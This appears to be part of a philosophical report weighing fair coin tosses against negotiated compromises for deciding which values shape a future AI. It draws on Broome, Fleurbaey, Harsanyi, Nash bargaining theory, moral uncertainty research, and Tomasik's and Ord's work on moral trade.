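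Bradley and Stefánsson argue that people's preference for known odds over unknown ones is independent evidence for this view. Suppose someone values a known one-half chance of winning a bet at 0.6. In a second bet, the chance is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The second bet is worth only 0.5 on average, so this person will choose the known odds. But the evidence is about what people prefer, and Bradley and Stefánsson also hold that a chance is good for a person whether or not that person prefers to have it. Someone could accept their explanation of the betting behaviour and reject this further claim.

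Their theory doesn't always favour equal odds. If chances benefit Ann and Bob differently, a group that maximises total good should sometimes give the better chance to the bolder of the two. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a group often won't know who is bolder, and that rewarding boldness would encourage people to become less cautious.

Others doubt that a chance is a good at all. David Wasserman questioned whether a chance can be distributed, and Tim Henning and Peter Stone have raised similar doubts. They question the idea that a lottery divides an indivisible good by giving everyone an equal share of it in the form of a chance. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, agrees that this isn't a real division. When two people cut a cake in half, each gets some and nothing is left to hand out. If they each take an even chance of the cake instead, the whole cake still has to be handed out, and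 whoever loses the draw ends up with no cake and no further chance of getting it.

This objection is a serious problem for Bradley and Stefánsson, because their explanation requires chances to be good for the people who have them. Epstein and Segal don't need that assumption, because the individuals in their model care only about what they are likely to get, and only the group prefers to toss a coin.

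### Broome's theory of fairness

Broome's account of why lotteries are fair, in *Fairness* (1991), also does not treat chances as goods. There may be many reasons to give someone a good, but Broome calls a reason a claim only if it is a duty owed to that person. Sick people have a claim to see a doctor, for example. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims should be satisfied equally.

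Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, illustrate the rule with Romeo, who owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. He can fairly pay Abram 10 and Benvolio 30, half of each debt. On Broome's theory, paying them 5 and 15 would be just as fair, because fairness concerns only how one person's treatment compares with another's. Broome thinks Romeo ought to pay as much as he can, but as a separate moral requirement. Wintein and Heilmann regard paying in full as part of fairness.

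When two people have equal claims to a single kidney, the only perfectly fair option is to give it to neither. But the benefit of saving a life normally outweighs this unfairness, so someone gets the kidney. A lottery is then the fairest way to decide, because it gives both people an equal chance, even though only one receives the kidney. Broome calls this "a sort of surrogate satisfaction". Piller argues that Henning and Stone misread the phrase as meaning that the chance replaces part of the kidney. Piller takes Broome to mean that equal chances partly meet the demand for equal treatment. On this reading, it doesn't matter whether a chance is itself a good.

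If claims are unequal, Broome recommends a lottery with unequal odds, because weaker claims "must not simply be overridden by stronger ones". The philosopher Brad Hooker objects with a case in which one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger. Even if a life matters a thousand times more than a finger, it seems wrong to give the second person a one in a thousand chance of the medicine. Piller replies that Broome's theory doesn't recommend a lottery here, since a lottery would risk the much greater unfairness of the weaker claim winning. Piller thinks a lottery is appropriate when claims are nearly equal, as when one of two workers has done slightly more than the other to earn an afternoon off.

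The odds in Broome's lottery resemble those of the Nash solution, which, when there is no compromise, gives each party a chance equal to its bargaining weight. The two match only if the weights measure the strength of the parties' claims. If P has 70 per cent of the weight because it controls more computers or soldiers, fairness in Broome's sense does not support giving P a 70 per cent chance.

### Why the argument doesn't favour a coin over a compromise

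Diamond's table compares a toss with an outright award. It contains no option that gives both parties something, so a preference for the toss shows only that a fair chance is better than no chance. Epstein and Segal make a similar point about their own theory, whose examples involve indivisible goods, where some inequality in the result is unavoidable. They note that the best outcome doesn't require a lottery when the feasible set is already convex without one, as in a market whose members dislike risk.

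Their function depends only on the parties' average utilities, which are 0.5 under both the fair toss and the compromise at k = 0.5, so it gives both options the same score, 0.75. It scores the compromise higher at k = 0.7 and the toss higher at k = 0.4, which matches both parties' preferences. At k = 0.4, with λ = 0.5, it also scores the compromise slightly below giving P everything.

Broome's theory is less favourable to the coin. If P and Q have equal claims, an equal compromise treats them equally in both the procedure and the result. A coin toss treats them equally only in the procedure, and an award to P does so in neither. At k = 0.5, where the coin and the compromise are equally good for each party, the compromise is therefore fairer. In Piller's example, parents whose children want different Sunday outings will first press them to agree on a compromise, and might offer a lottery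 only if that fails. The children may even refuse the lottery because they would rather stay at home than see a brother or sister win.

The children's reaction also shows why fairness alone can't settle the matter. A breakdown at (0, 0) and a nearly worthless compromise at k = 0.01 are both perfectly fair in Broome's sense. At k = 0.4, someone who accepts Broome's theory must weigh the greater fairness of the compromise against a loss of 0.1 to each party. Anyone who breaks the tie at k = 0.5 in favour of the compromise still faces the conflict with ex ante Pareto at k = 0.499.

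The strongest support for the coin toss comes from Bradley and Stefánsson's claim that a chance is good for a person even if that person doesn't prefer it. A group that accepted this could value the toss more than P and Q do, and so prefer it at k = 0.5. It would then also prefer the toss to a slightly better compromise, even though both parties would prefer the compromise. Few parties to a real bargain would accept a deal that was worse by their own standards because somebody else thought the chance was good for them.

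### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi answered Diamond in 1975 by denying that fair chances have any value of their own. Part of his argument, as Segal summarises it, is that lotteries don't create equal allocations, because one person ends up with the good and the other doesn't. Epstein and Segal say only that they don't accept this view and that a coherent theory of social choice doesn't require it. They have shown that someone can consistently value fair chances, but this doesn't give Harsanyi a reason to value them.

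Harsanyi also argued that even if randomness had value, nobody would need to add any. People's genes and the accidents of their lives already result from what he called "the great biological lottery produced by nature", and he asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer. In one of his examples, doctors can reassign people's genes at random. Hardly anyone thinks this would improve on the genes people already have, yet a believer in fair chances seems committed to thinking it would.

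Epstein and Segal reply that a draw is better only when the competing claims balance. Before birth, everyone had an equal chance of good genes. Once the genes have been assigned, the claims no longer balance, and a second draw would make things worse. They add that a utilitarian is in a weaker position, since a weighted sum comes out the same whether people's genes are left alone or shuffled. The same principle answers the complaint that a believer in fair chances would have to keep tossing the coin forever, a problem usually illustrated by Mark Machina's example of a mother with one treat and two children. Bradley and Stefansson (2025), in *Fairness, ambiguity and dynamic consistency*, examine whether their own account of fair chances can avoid this kind of inconsistency.

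The reply leaves open when to start counting chances. Suppose P's supporters are the first to build a powerful AI, largely through luck. If luck has already given P and Q an equal opportunity, Q has had its fair chance and P may go ahead. But if the counting starts when the AI is ready, the claims still balance and Q is owed a coin toss. Epstein and Segal say their model doesn't fix the starting time or the weights that apply then, so people who accept the whole model could still disagree about whether Q is owed a toss.

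Some reasons to use a lottery also don't depend on fair chances having value of their own. In 1841 the crew of an overloaded longboat put some passengers overboard after a shipwreck. At the trial of one of the crew, a seaman called Holmes, Judge Baldwin said they should have drawn lots, partly because there was no other way "to guard against partiality and oppression". Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, makes a similar argument about school places in Brighton and Hove, where a lottery caused a public outcry. A lottery keeps out unjust influences that an auction would let in, and an artificial lottery may be better than a natural one if people suspect the natural one is biased. Harsanyi could accept these reasons, because they justify the draw by what it prevents. They apply with some force to a group that has a stake in the result when it chooses values for an AI.

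### Whether a value system can be owed a fair chance

Diamond's citizens and Broome's patients are people. A party to a bargain over AI values may instead be a value system, such as total utilitarianism, and it isn't obvious that anyone can treat a value system unfairly.

On Broome's account, a claim is a duty owed to the candidate, and nobody owes anything to a theory, so a theory seems to have no claim to a fair chance. This is clearest where the parties are moral theories between which one person is undecided. If James, the donor torn between poverty and animal welfare, gives his whole budget to relieving poverty without tossing a coin, he hasn't wronged the theory that favors helping animals. The animals might have a complaint, but it would be about their suffering, not the theory's lack of a chance. For parties of this kind, the case for a lottery has to rest on its ranking above the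 alternatives according to each theory.

There are two ways to defend the opposite answer. One is to say that the claim belongs to the community that holds the values. Wintein and Heilmann argue that groups can have claims that none of their members has alone. In their example, Anna works on a project for one day a week and Beta for three, and the result is worth 20. They are jointly owed the whole 20, though neither is owed it alone. Similarly, a religious community might be owed a chance to shape the future that no single believer could demand. But the duty is still owed to people, so it would lapse if a value system had no living supporters.

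The other defence relies on impartiality. Epstein and Segal's theorem requires parties with consistent preferences and a group that sometimes judges their claims to be balanced, but the parties need not be people. If a designer has no reason to favour bliss over wisdom, picking bliss outright is arbitrary in a way that tossing a coin is not. But this may be a criticism of the designer's conduct, like Judge Baldwin's criticism of the crew, and it doesn't show that wisdom was owed anything.

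If only the holders of values can be owed fairness, the case for a fair chance still requires showing that they have claims of the relevant kind. Piller notes that not every need creates a claim. Someone who needs an onion for dinner might have a claim on a neighbour they have helped, but not on most other people. People plausibly have a claim to a say in how an AI will treat them, but it is harder to see who would owe them a distant galaxy arranged as they prefer.

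Counting holders also affects which odds are fair. Suppose 90 people hold P's values and 10 hold Q's, and all have equal claims. A fair coin gives all 100 people the same chance of getting the future they want, whereas drawing one person's name at random gives P's supporters a 90 per cent chance and Q's supporters only 10 per cent. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, likewise concludes that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one. He nevertheless thinks that one should save the five without a toss, because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. Applied to P and Q, this reasoning supports either even odds or an outright win for the majority, so anyone who wants each side's odds to match its number of supporters needs a different argument.

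## The case that fairness must show in the world that results

Suppose P and Q toss a fair coin and P wins. P's values now shape the whole future, just as they would if the designers had given P everything without a toss. Q had an even chance beforehand, but that chance does not make the resulting future reflect Q's values any more. Ex post egalitarians therefore object to the coin toss. They hold that unequal results are bad and that a group should judge a lottery by its possible results.

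Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, argues that a coin gives both sides only the illusion that they can win. The argument starts with a device that has the winner's name written on it. If an impartial group reads P's name, it should think the device no better than an outright award to P, and the same goes for Q. If nobody can read the name, the group still knows that it would reach that judgment whichever name it read. A coin is like the device with the hidden name, because the way someone throws it settles how it lands. Fleurbaey adds that a truly random process would make no practical difference, since one side is still bound to lose.

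Someone who shares Diamond's view will ask how the name got onto the device. Fleurbaey accepts that a toss is better than an award based on favouritism, and so supposes that an earlier toss chose the winner. Epstein and Segal would agree with Fleurbaey that a second toss then adds nothing, because the claims no longer balance after the first toss. They disagree only about an award made without a toss, and the hidden name doesn't settle that case.

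### Three prospects with the same averages

The ex post view is easiest to see when each party's prospects stay the same and only the results differ.

| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sure split | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Coin for everything | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Shared fate | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The shared fate might be an all-or-nothing plan to build a society as blissful as P wants and as wise as Q wants. Each prospect is worth 0.5 to each party on average, so any criterion based only on these averages ranks all three equally. Ex post egalitarians rank the coin last because it always leaves one party with everything and the other with nothing, while the other two prospects always leave them equally well off.

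Not every egalitarian formula gives this ranking. One formula adds up the square roots of the parties' utilities, so that gains to the worse-off party count for more. The split then scores 1.41, while the coin and the shared fate both score 1. The shared fate ranks no higher than the coin, although it never creates inequality, and it ranks below the split, although both parties are indifferent between the two. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, objects that a concern for equality can't justify more caution than the parties themselves have when everyone will fare equally well whatever happens.

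Some people would instead put the shared fate last. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney noted that many prefer one certain death to an even chance of two deaths. Fleurbaey suspects this preference rests on an illusion. Equity favours giving n people a 1/n chance of all gaining $10 together over giving one person $10 for certain, and the same should hold for losses. He makes an exception for disasters that also prevent later generations from existing. That exception could apply to P and Q's plan if its failure would end humanity, unless their utilities already account for the people who would never live.

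### Fleurbaey's criterion

Fleurbaey's solution is to convert each possible result into a single number, its equally distributed equivalent. This is the level of utility that, if every party had it, would make the world just as good as the actual result. The criterion ranks prospects by the average of this number. With the square-root measure, the equivalent of a result (p, q) is

((√p + √q)/2)².

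For P's ideal, (1, 0), this is (1/2)² = 0.25. Q's ideal gives the same figure, so the coin scores 0.25.

| Prospect | Average for each party | Fleurbaey's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Sure split | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shared fate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin for everything | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Coin between (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| Compromise at k = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A group that uses this measure prefers the compromise at k = 0.4 to a coin toss for everything, although both parties prefer the coin toss. This violates ex ante Pareto, as happens whenever k is between 0.25 and 0.5. A coin toss between the two lopsided agreements loses much less, because even the loser gets 0.3.

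The criterion leaves open how much equality is worth. If the equivalent is the average utility, the coin scores 0.5 and the clash disappears. If it is the utility of the worse-off party, the coin scores 0, and the group prefers even the nearly worthless compromise at k = 0.01. The square root is one of many choices between these extremes.

Fleurbaey derives the criterion from three conditions. One prospect is better than another if it has a better result in every possible state of the world. If everyone is certain to fare equally well, the group should follow their average utility. And if nothing is uncertain, making everyone better off is an improvement. Suppose the group thinks (1, 0) and (0, 1) are each as good as (0.25, 0.25). The first condition then implies that a coin toss between the two ideals is as good as 0.25 for everyone. The second requires the group to rank this below a sure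 0.4 for everyone.

Fleurbaey illustrates the first condition with a change in climate that will either help the high latitudes and harm the low ones or do the reverse. Either way, the resulting distribution of wellbeing is much worse. If nobody's expected wellbeing falls, the change is harmless by an ex ante criterion, but anyone applying the same criterion after the event would call it a disaster.

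In *Inequality and Uncertainty*, Adler and Sanchirico (2006) prove that every welfare function with some concern for equality, not just the square root, must conflict with ex ante Pareto somewhere if a group applies it to results, as Harsanyi's theorem would suggest. They compare a policy that gives 900 units of wellbeing to either Janet or John at random with one that gives 400 to each for certain. Both people expect 450 from the first, but someone who cares enough about equal results will choose the second. Adler and Sanchirico side with the ex post approach.

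Fleurbaey assumes that one person's utility is comparable with another's, which is a further difficulty in a bargain over AI values because P's and Q's scales have arbitrary zero points. Adding 1 to all of Q's utilities doesn't change Q's preferences, but P's ideal then becomes (1, 1) and scores 1, while the coin scores 0.75 and the compromise at k = 0.4 scores 0.82. The best option is now to give P everything. Before designers can use the criterion, they have to decide how badly off each party would be if it lost. The Nash solution doesn't require this judgment.

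### The argument from full information

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, use an example to explain why a group should override a preference that both parties share. A stranger, Teresa, can treat two children, Adam and Bill, before they go blind. One medicine leaves both with a considerable visual impairment, which has a value of 0.8 for each. The other preserves one child's sight perfectly, a value of 1, and leaves the other severely impaired, a value of 0.65. Each child is equally likely to keep perfect sight, so the risky medicine has an expected value of 0.825 for each.

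Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that Teresa cares about the worse-off child as well as the total. If she knew which child would do badly, she would choose the equal medicine, although it produces a smaller total (1.6 against 1.65). She doesn't know whether it will be Adam or Bill, but in either case she should choose the equal medicine for that child's sake. They conclude that she should choose it now. On their principle, people who know that they would rank two options the same way in every possible state of the world should already rank them that way.

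A guardian who knew only the odds would choose the risky medicine for either child. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that this preference comes from ignorance. If Teresa knew that Bill would do badly but his guardian did not know this, she couldn't justify the risky medicine to Bill by saying that his guardian had agreed to it. Even when nobody knows who will lose, she can work out that two fully informed guardians would disagree, so she can't appeal to their unanimous support.

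The same reasoning applies to P and Q at k = 0.4. A designer who thinks the compromise is better than both P's ideal and Q's knows before the toss that the coin will produce something worse. But a designer who thinks either ideal is better than the compromise does not have this reason to refuse the coin. The story depends on a similar assumption about Teresa's values. By the square-root measure, a result of (1, 0.65) is as good as 0.816 for both children, so Teresa must care more about equality than that measure implies, or she would choose the risky medicine even with full information.

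The argument doesn't apply when everyone shares the same fate. Someone who knew the outcome would choose the plan over the compromise only if the plan was going to succeed. Full information therefore wouldn't lead to the same choice in every case, so Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve keep ex ante Pareto here.

*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* raises a different doubt about the parties' unanimity. It argues that the principle is incomplete until we specify how to pick people out. Under the coin, P and Q each have a prospect of 0.5, but if we pick them out as the winner and the loser, their prospects are 1 and 0, and the loser would do better under the compromise. If a prospect must be better for everyone however we pick them out, ex ante Pareto no longer supports the coin.

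### Replies in defence of the coin

Believers in fair chances can accept the principle of full information and still choose the coin. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve agree that if an equal chance makes an unequal result less unfair, the description of the result should include that chance. The chance has no value to Q after Q loses, but Q still had it. The designer must then compare the compromise with an unequal world in which the loser had a fair chance. At k = 0.4, the fair chance would have to add more than 0.15 to the coin's score of 0.25 to change the decision.

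A chance can also affect the life of someone who loses the draw. Fleurbaey suggests counting the time before the draw, when the eventual loser still has reason to hope. A loser who lived in hope for years has had a better life than someone who never had a chance, so a later draw is better than an earlier one. This benefit matters little to a party that cares mainly about the millions of years after the draw, and a value system cannot feel hope. Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) continue the effort to include fair chances in an ex post approach in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*.

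P's and Q's ideal futures may also contain different people. For choices that affect who will exist, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey argue in *Priority or Equality for Possible People?* that we should consider both how well each person's life turns out and how well that person could expect it to go, given that they exist. So even two of the main critics of ex ante Pareto give expectations some weight.

The most important reply for a bargain is that Adam and Bill, if they were adults who understood the odds, could tell Teresa that the risk was theirs to take. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that respecting people's autonomy requires deferring to poorly informed preferences. They add that it requires deference only on matters that people have a right to decide, and the medicine belongs to Teresa. But they accept that if Adam and Bill had both asked an agent to promote their expected interests, the agent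 might have good reason to do what both want.

That exception covers much of bargaining. Parties to an actual negotiation decide about resources and powers they hold themselves, and an engineer who carries out their agreement is their agent. Full information would also prevent the bargain, because if P knew it would win the toss, it would refuse any compromise worth less than 1. So although an impartial outsider can use the argument to decide what to choose, it doesn't show what P and Q would agree to.

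Designers who only imagine a bargain are closer to Teresa, especially if they also have a public duty to treat people fairly. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve take this view of the US task force that decided in 2009 against recommending routine breast screening for women in their forties. The task force judged that screening would do each woman slightly more harm than good on average. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think its members, as public officials, should also have given special weight to the women who would end up worst off because nobody had found their cancer in time.

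Fleurbaey considers another problem more serious for the criterion than the clash with ex ante Pareto. Suppose Ann has 2 units of utility for certain and could exchange them for an even chance of 4 or nothing. Bob has 2 either way. The exchange doesn't change Ann's average or affect Bob, but it lowers the group's score on the square-root measure from 2 to 1.71. If Ann were alone, the score would stay at 2, so Bob's presence makes her gamble score worse even though the gamble doesn't affect him.

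The dead are bystanders of this kind. If they count, a group may need to know how well past generations lived before it can decide which risks to take now. If they don't, the group's rankings can change as people die. Fleurbaey proves that the problem is general. Suppose a group accepts any gamble that raises the average of the people who share it equally and leaves everyone else's utility certain and unchanged. If the group also follows the first of Fleurbaey's three conditions, it can only rank prospects by a weighted sum, which has no concern for equality. Designers who want equal results must therefore let bystanders influence which gambles are acceptable.

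### Agreements made before and after uncertainty clears

Fleurbaey's criterion ranks the compromise at k = 0.4 above the coin before the toss, and above the winner's ideal after it. The Nash product is higher for the coin before the toss, but once P has won, it is 0 for P's ideal and 0.16 for the compromise, so anyone who applied the formula again would abandon the result of the toss. The sum of utilities is 1 for the coin before the toss and 1 for the winner's ideal afterwards, against 0.8 for the compromise both times.

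Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, examines how far a rule's answer depends on when the parties apply it. Suppose they will face one of two bargaining problems but don't yet know which. They can agree now on what to do in each case, or wait and bargain once they know. A rule has no timing effect if each party expects the same from both approaches. In symbols, if problem S has probability λ and problem T has probability 1 − λ, the rule F satisfies

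F(λS + (1 − λ)T) = λF(S) + (1 − λ)F(T).

In an example from Baris (2012), *Essays on Uncertainty in Public Economics and Cooperative Bargaining*, the Nash solution fails this test. Two travellers in the desert find a well holding 10 gallons. One has a nine-gallon container. The other has a one-gallon bottle and a leaky two-gallon container, which wastes a gallon for every gallon it holds. If both value water in proportion to the amount, the Nash solution gives 5.5 gallons to the first traveller and 2.75 to the second, and wastes the remaining 1.75.

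Now suppose they bargain before either has found a container, and each is equally likely to find the good one. If they wait to bargain until they have found the containers, each expects the average of 5.5 and 2.75 gallons, or 4.125. If they agree now, the Nash solution is to put nine gallons in the good container and one in the bottle, whoever finds them, so each expects 5 gallons. Under the utilitarian rule, which maximises the total, the split is nine and one whenever they bargain.

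Myerson proves that any rule that always picks a Pareto optimal point and has no timing effect must be utilitarian. He also considers a weaker condition, which Baris describes as favouring early agreements over delayed ones. Rules that satisfy this condition, Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) adds that, for two people, the rules without a timing effect are the utilitarian ones that break ties in an egalitarian way.

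The classic utilitarian solution avoids the timing effect, but Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, points out that it depends on comparing one person's utility with another's, so parties could manipulate it by changing their scales. Scaling each party's utility from 0 at the disagreement point to 1 at its best result prevents this. Baris shows that the resulting rule has no timing effect as long as each party's best result is the same in all the possible bargaining problems.

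Myerson's theorem doesn't favour the compromise. The utilitarian rule is consistent over time because it depends only on total utility, not on who gets it, and at k = 0.5 the coin, the compromise and an outright award to P all have the same total. An ex post egalitarian can also judge consistently before and after the toss, but must give up ex ante Pareto. Fleurbaey proves that no impartial ranking can combine ex ante Pareto, even a minimal concern for equality, and agreement with a fully informed judge.

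### Splitting the pot

When each cause's value is proportional to the money spent on it, then under the Nash solution, it is equally good for James to split his budget between poverty and animal welfare or to draw lots to decide which cause gets all of it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against using bargaining theory to handle moral uncertainty.

They begin with the anecdotal observation that many people in James's position feel strongly drawn to splitting the money. The main rival to the bargaining approach, maximising expected choiceworthiness, can't explain this preference when values are proportional to spending. It scores each option by adding up the theories' valuations, weighted by James's confidence in each theory, so he should give everything to the cause with the higher score, or regard every division as equally good if the scores tie. The Nash solution seems to explain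 the preference better, because if James has 60 per cent confidence in the theory that favours relieving poverty, the best division gives poverty 60 per cent of the budget. But a draw that gives poverty a 60 per cent chance of the whole budget has the same Nash product.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt trace this to how the Nash product treats averages. Suppose one act is worth 2 to the first theory and 1 to the second in one state of the world, and the reverse in another state. A second act is worth 2 to the first theory and 1 to the second in both states. If the states are equally likely and James is equally confident in the two theories, the rival approach ranks the acts equally. The Nash product ranks the first act higher because it is worth 1.5 to each theory on average. Yet in either state, the first act leaves one theory with twice as much as the other.

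They doubt that this even-handedness is what attracts people to splitting, since donors who want to split would generally be less happy to draw lots. They prefer the rival's conclusion that either the values aren't proportional to spending or splitting isn't better than giving everything to one cause. One defence is that many donors' separate draws would average out to a split. They reply that this uses an answer about moral uncertainty to help solve a coordination problem, and that it is better to settle the question about uncertainty in the abstract first.

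Their criticism is fair against anyone who cites the appeal of splitting as evidence for the Nash solution, because the same formula scores the draw just as highly. It gives less support to the rival, which also ranks the split and the draw equally when the scores tie. If the values aren't proportional because each cause benefits less from the second half of the budget than from the first, the Nash solution will rank the split higher too. Their claim about what donors would accept is a conjecture, even if a plausible one.

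An ex post view explains the conjecture better than either approach. Donors who would split but wouldn't draw lots may want both causes to receive some money. If James is equally confident in the two theories, Fleurbaey's criterion with the square-root measure scores the split at 0.5 and the draw at 0.25. But Fleurbaey designed the criterion for people, and a moral theory isn't badly off when James ignores it. He would need some other reason to want both theories partly satisfied in the actual world.

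Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judge the bargaining approach inferior to at least one version of its rival in their 2019 draft, but call the comparison an open question in their published 2024 article. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop a different bargaining approach designed to support splitting in proportion to confidence. They say philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, although no earlier account of moral uncertainty supports it.

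Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a similar donor and assumes that, on each theory, a sure donation is at least as good as a lottery with the same average donation. Neither theory therefore ranks the draw above the split, but a risk-neutral theory ranks them equally.

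## The case for a compromise future

Both parties prefer a compromise to a fair coin toss whenever the compromise is worth more than 0.5 to each of them. Much of the positive case for a compromise future therefore consists of reasons to expect that such compromises exist.

### A deal between ecologists and animal welfarists

Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values on the whole future (*Gains from Trade through Compromise*). Deep ecologists want to preserve the Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the suffering of wild animals. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side values its own victory at 100 and the other's at 0. They are equally strong, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

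But the ecologists care about some parts of an ecosystem more than others. They may value the diversity of species more than the number of organisms, and large, majestic animals more than termites. Some might accept lifelike robot animals, or simulations of wildlife that leave out the suffering. The welfarists could therefore offer to remove only 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and to keep some of every kind. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists would find this about 60 per cent as good as complete victory. Each side would then be certain of getting about 60 per cent of the value of complete victory.

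The extra 10 comes from choosing which animals to remove. If the ecologists valued every animal equally, removing 60 per cent would leave them with 40. The two sides' values would then always add up to 100, so an equal deal would be worth 50 to each, the same as the race.

A fair coin toss would also end the race and save both sides the resources they would spend on it, but each side would still have an expected value of only 50.

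A compromise doesn't require either side to sympathise with the other. Tomasik has serious reservations about colonising space but would let others pursue it, in the hope that they would keep safeguards against suffering in return. When the sides are unequal, Tomasik expects each side's share to depend on its chance of winning a fight, and cites the political scientist James Fearon's similar claim about states that could go to war. Tomasik accepts that this amounts to "might makes right". A compromise reached this way can benefit both sides without being fair in Broome's sense.

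People also reject deals that appear to benefit them. Tomasik notes that offering people money for a concession on a sacred value, such as a holy site, seems to make them less willing to concede. They are more willing to give up one sacred value in return for another.

Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, compares a coin toss with a deal. Two people have different projects for a Sunday afternoon. Either project would go much better if they worked on it together, but each thinks that joining the other's project would be slightly worse than working on their own project alone. They could toss a coin to decide which project to share. Or they could choose one person's project, and that person could redirect some of their donations to a charity the other prefers.

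Suppose working alone is worth 5 to each person. Sharing the first person's project is worth 8 to the first and 4 to the second, and sharing the second person's project is worth the reverse. A coin flip between the two projects is therefore worth 6 to each. Suppose the first person can also redirect a donation, which is 1.5 worse for them and 3 better for the second person. Sharing the first person's project and redirecting the donation is worth 6.5 to the first and 7 to the second, so both prefer it to the coin flip. Ord finds that side payments generally beat the coin flip unless the value of a payment changes sharply with its size. People who disagree about one thing can usually find something else that one of them cares about more than the other does.

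### Dividing the galaxies

Dividing the galaxies between common-sense ethics and total utilitarianism is an extreme case of such a trade. A common-sense utopia might fit comfortably in the Milky Way, so its supporters would gain little from a second galaxy. Total utilitarians want as much space as possible, but the Milky Way is a tiny fraction of what they could reach. Forethought concludes that each group would get a future very close to the best possible by its own standards. In this report's terms, k would be close to 1, about twice what a fair coin toss offers.

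Other differences leave room for trade. Forethought suggests that some groups might want rocky planets to live on while others want to preserve beautiful regions of space. Some might care especially about our own solar system, or want resources soon, while others don't mind where or when they get them. Groups may also differ in their attitudes to risk, which would matter because even an advanced civilisation might not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

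Tomasik describes two ways to carry out such an agreement before anyone sends out the first self-replicating probes. The factions could divide the universe among themselves, or they could agree on one compromise and have every probe spread it. The second method would prevent any faction from cheating by colonising more than its share, but it would give up most of the advantage of the galactic division, which depends on doing different things in different places.

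These gains depend on the parties wanting different resources or needing different amounts. If both want as much as possible of the same resources, and each values half of them half as much as all of them, an even division is worth 0.5 to each, the same as the coin flip. To do better than the coin flip, they need to use the same resources in ways that both value.

### Hybrid goods

A hybrid good, in Forethought's terminology, is something that satisfies several value systems at once, such as a society that is both very blissful and very wise. If such a society gives each side 90 per cent of what it could get from the same resources, k is 0.9. An even division would give each side half the resources, and a coin toss would give each a 50 per cent chance of getting all of them.

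Forethought's 2026 essay *Moral public goods are a big deal* points out a limit on these gains. If two parties control one galaxy each and value resources in proportion to their amount, even a perfect hybrid can only double what each gets. For a hundredfold gain, a hundred parties would need a single good that is nearly ideal for all of them, and Forethought doubts that one would usually exist.

A compromise future can beat a lottery even if it is far from ideal for every party. In a fair draw among a hundred parties, each has a 1 per cent chance of winning, so a compromise that gives every party just 2 per cent of what it wants is worth twice as much to each of them as the draw. As the number of parties grows, good compromises become harder to find, but they also need to give each party less to beat the lottery.

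Better technology could make hybrids harder to find even for two parties. People with different theories of wellbeing agree on many goals today because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. Forethought expects this agreement to weaken as people become able to pursue their ultimate aims more precisely. A life designed purely for pleasure might be uniform bliss with few preferences, which someone who values satisfying preferences might consider a poor life. A society that serves both views well with today's technology could then be far from the best that better technology would allow, by the standards of either view.

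### Dividing a fortune in proportion to confidence

People also feel drawn to compromise when the disagreement is within one person. In a case that Kaczmarek and colleagues call Torn Up, Jane intends to give away her fortune. Under one moral theory she should pay for deworming pills for distant children, under another she should support local soup kitchens, and she can't decide between the theories. They think she should divide the money in proportion to her confidence in each theory, a principle they call Proportionality. If she is 60 per cent confident in the first theory, she should give 60 per cent of the money to deworming.

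Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives a very different answer. Suppose the first theory says that a dollar does five times as much good when spent on deworming as on soup kitchens, and the second says the reverse. If Jane spends d per cent of her fortune on deworming, the first theory scores her choice at 100 + 4d and the second at 500 − 4d. Weighting these scores by her confidence gives

0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d.

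The score is highest when d is 100, so she should give everything to deworming. This scores 340, compared with 308 for the proportional split.

Kaczmarek and colleagues object that this method selects the best gamble between the theories, when Jane needs the best compromise. They also doubt that two moral theories can share a scale, which the calculation requires. In their alternative, each theory has a representative who starts with a share of Jane's money equal to her confidence in that theory. The representatives may spend their shares as they like, and they make a contract only if both gain from it. In Torn Up, they have nothing to trade, so the money stays divided 60 to 40.

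As with James's budget, a lottery would be as good as the split by either theory's standards, provided it gave deworming a 60 per cent chance of the whole fortune. The representatives therefore have no reason to exchange the split for the lottery, and no reason to refuse the exchange. The model results in a split only because it starts with one. If each representative started with a lottery ticket instead, the same reasoning would leave the lottery in place.

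The starting point is easier to defend when the parties are real and already own their resources. If P controls 60 per cent of the resources and Q 40 per cent, the future will be divided unless both agree to gamble. For an imaginary bargain inside one person's head, Proportionality rests mainly on the intuition that Jane should split the money.

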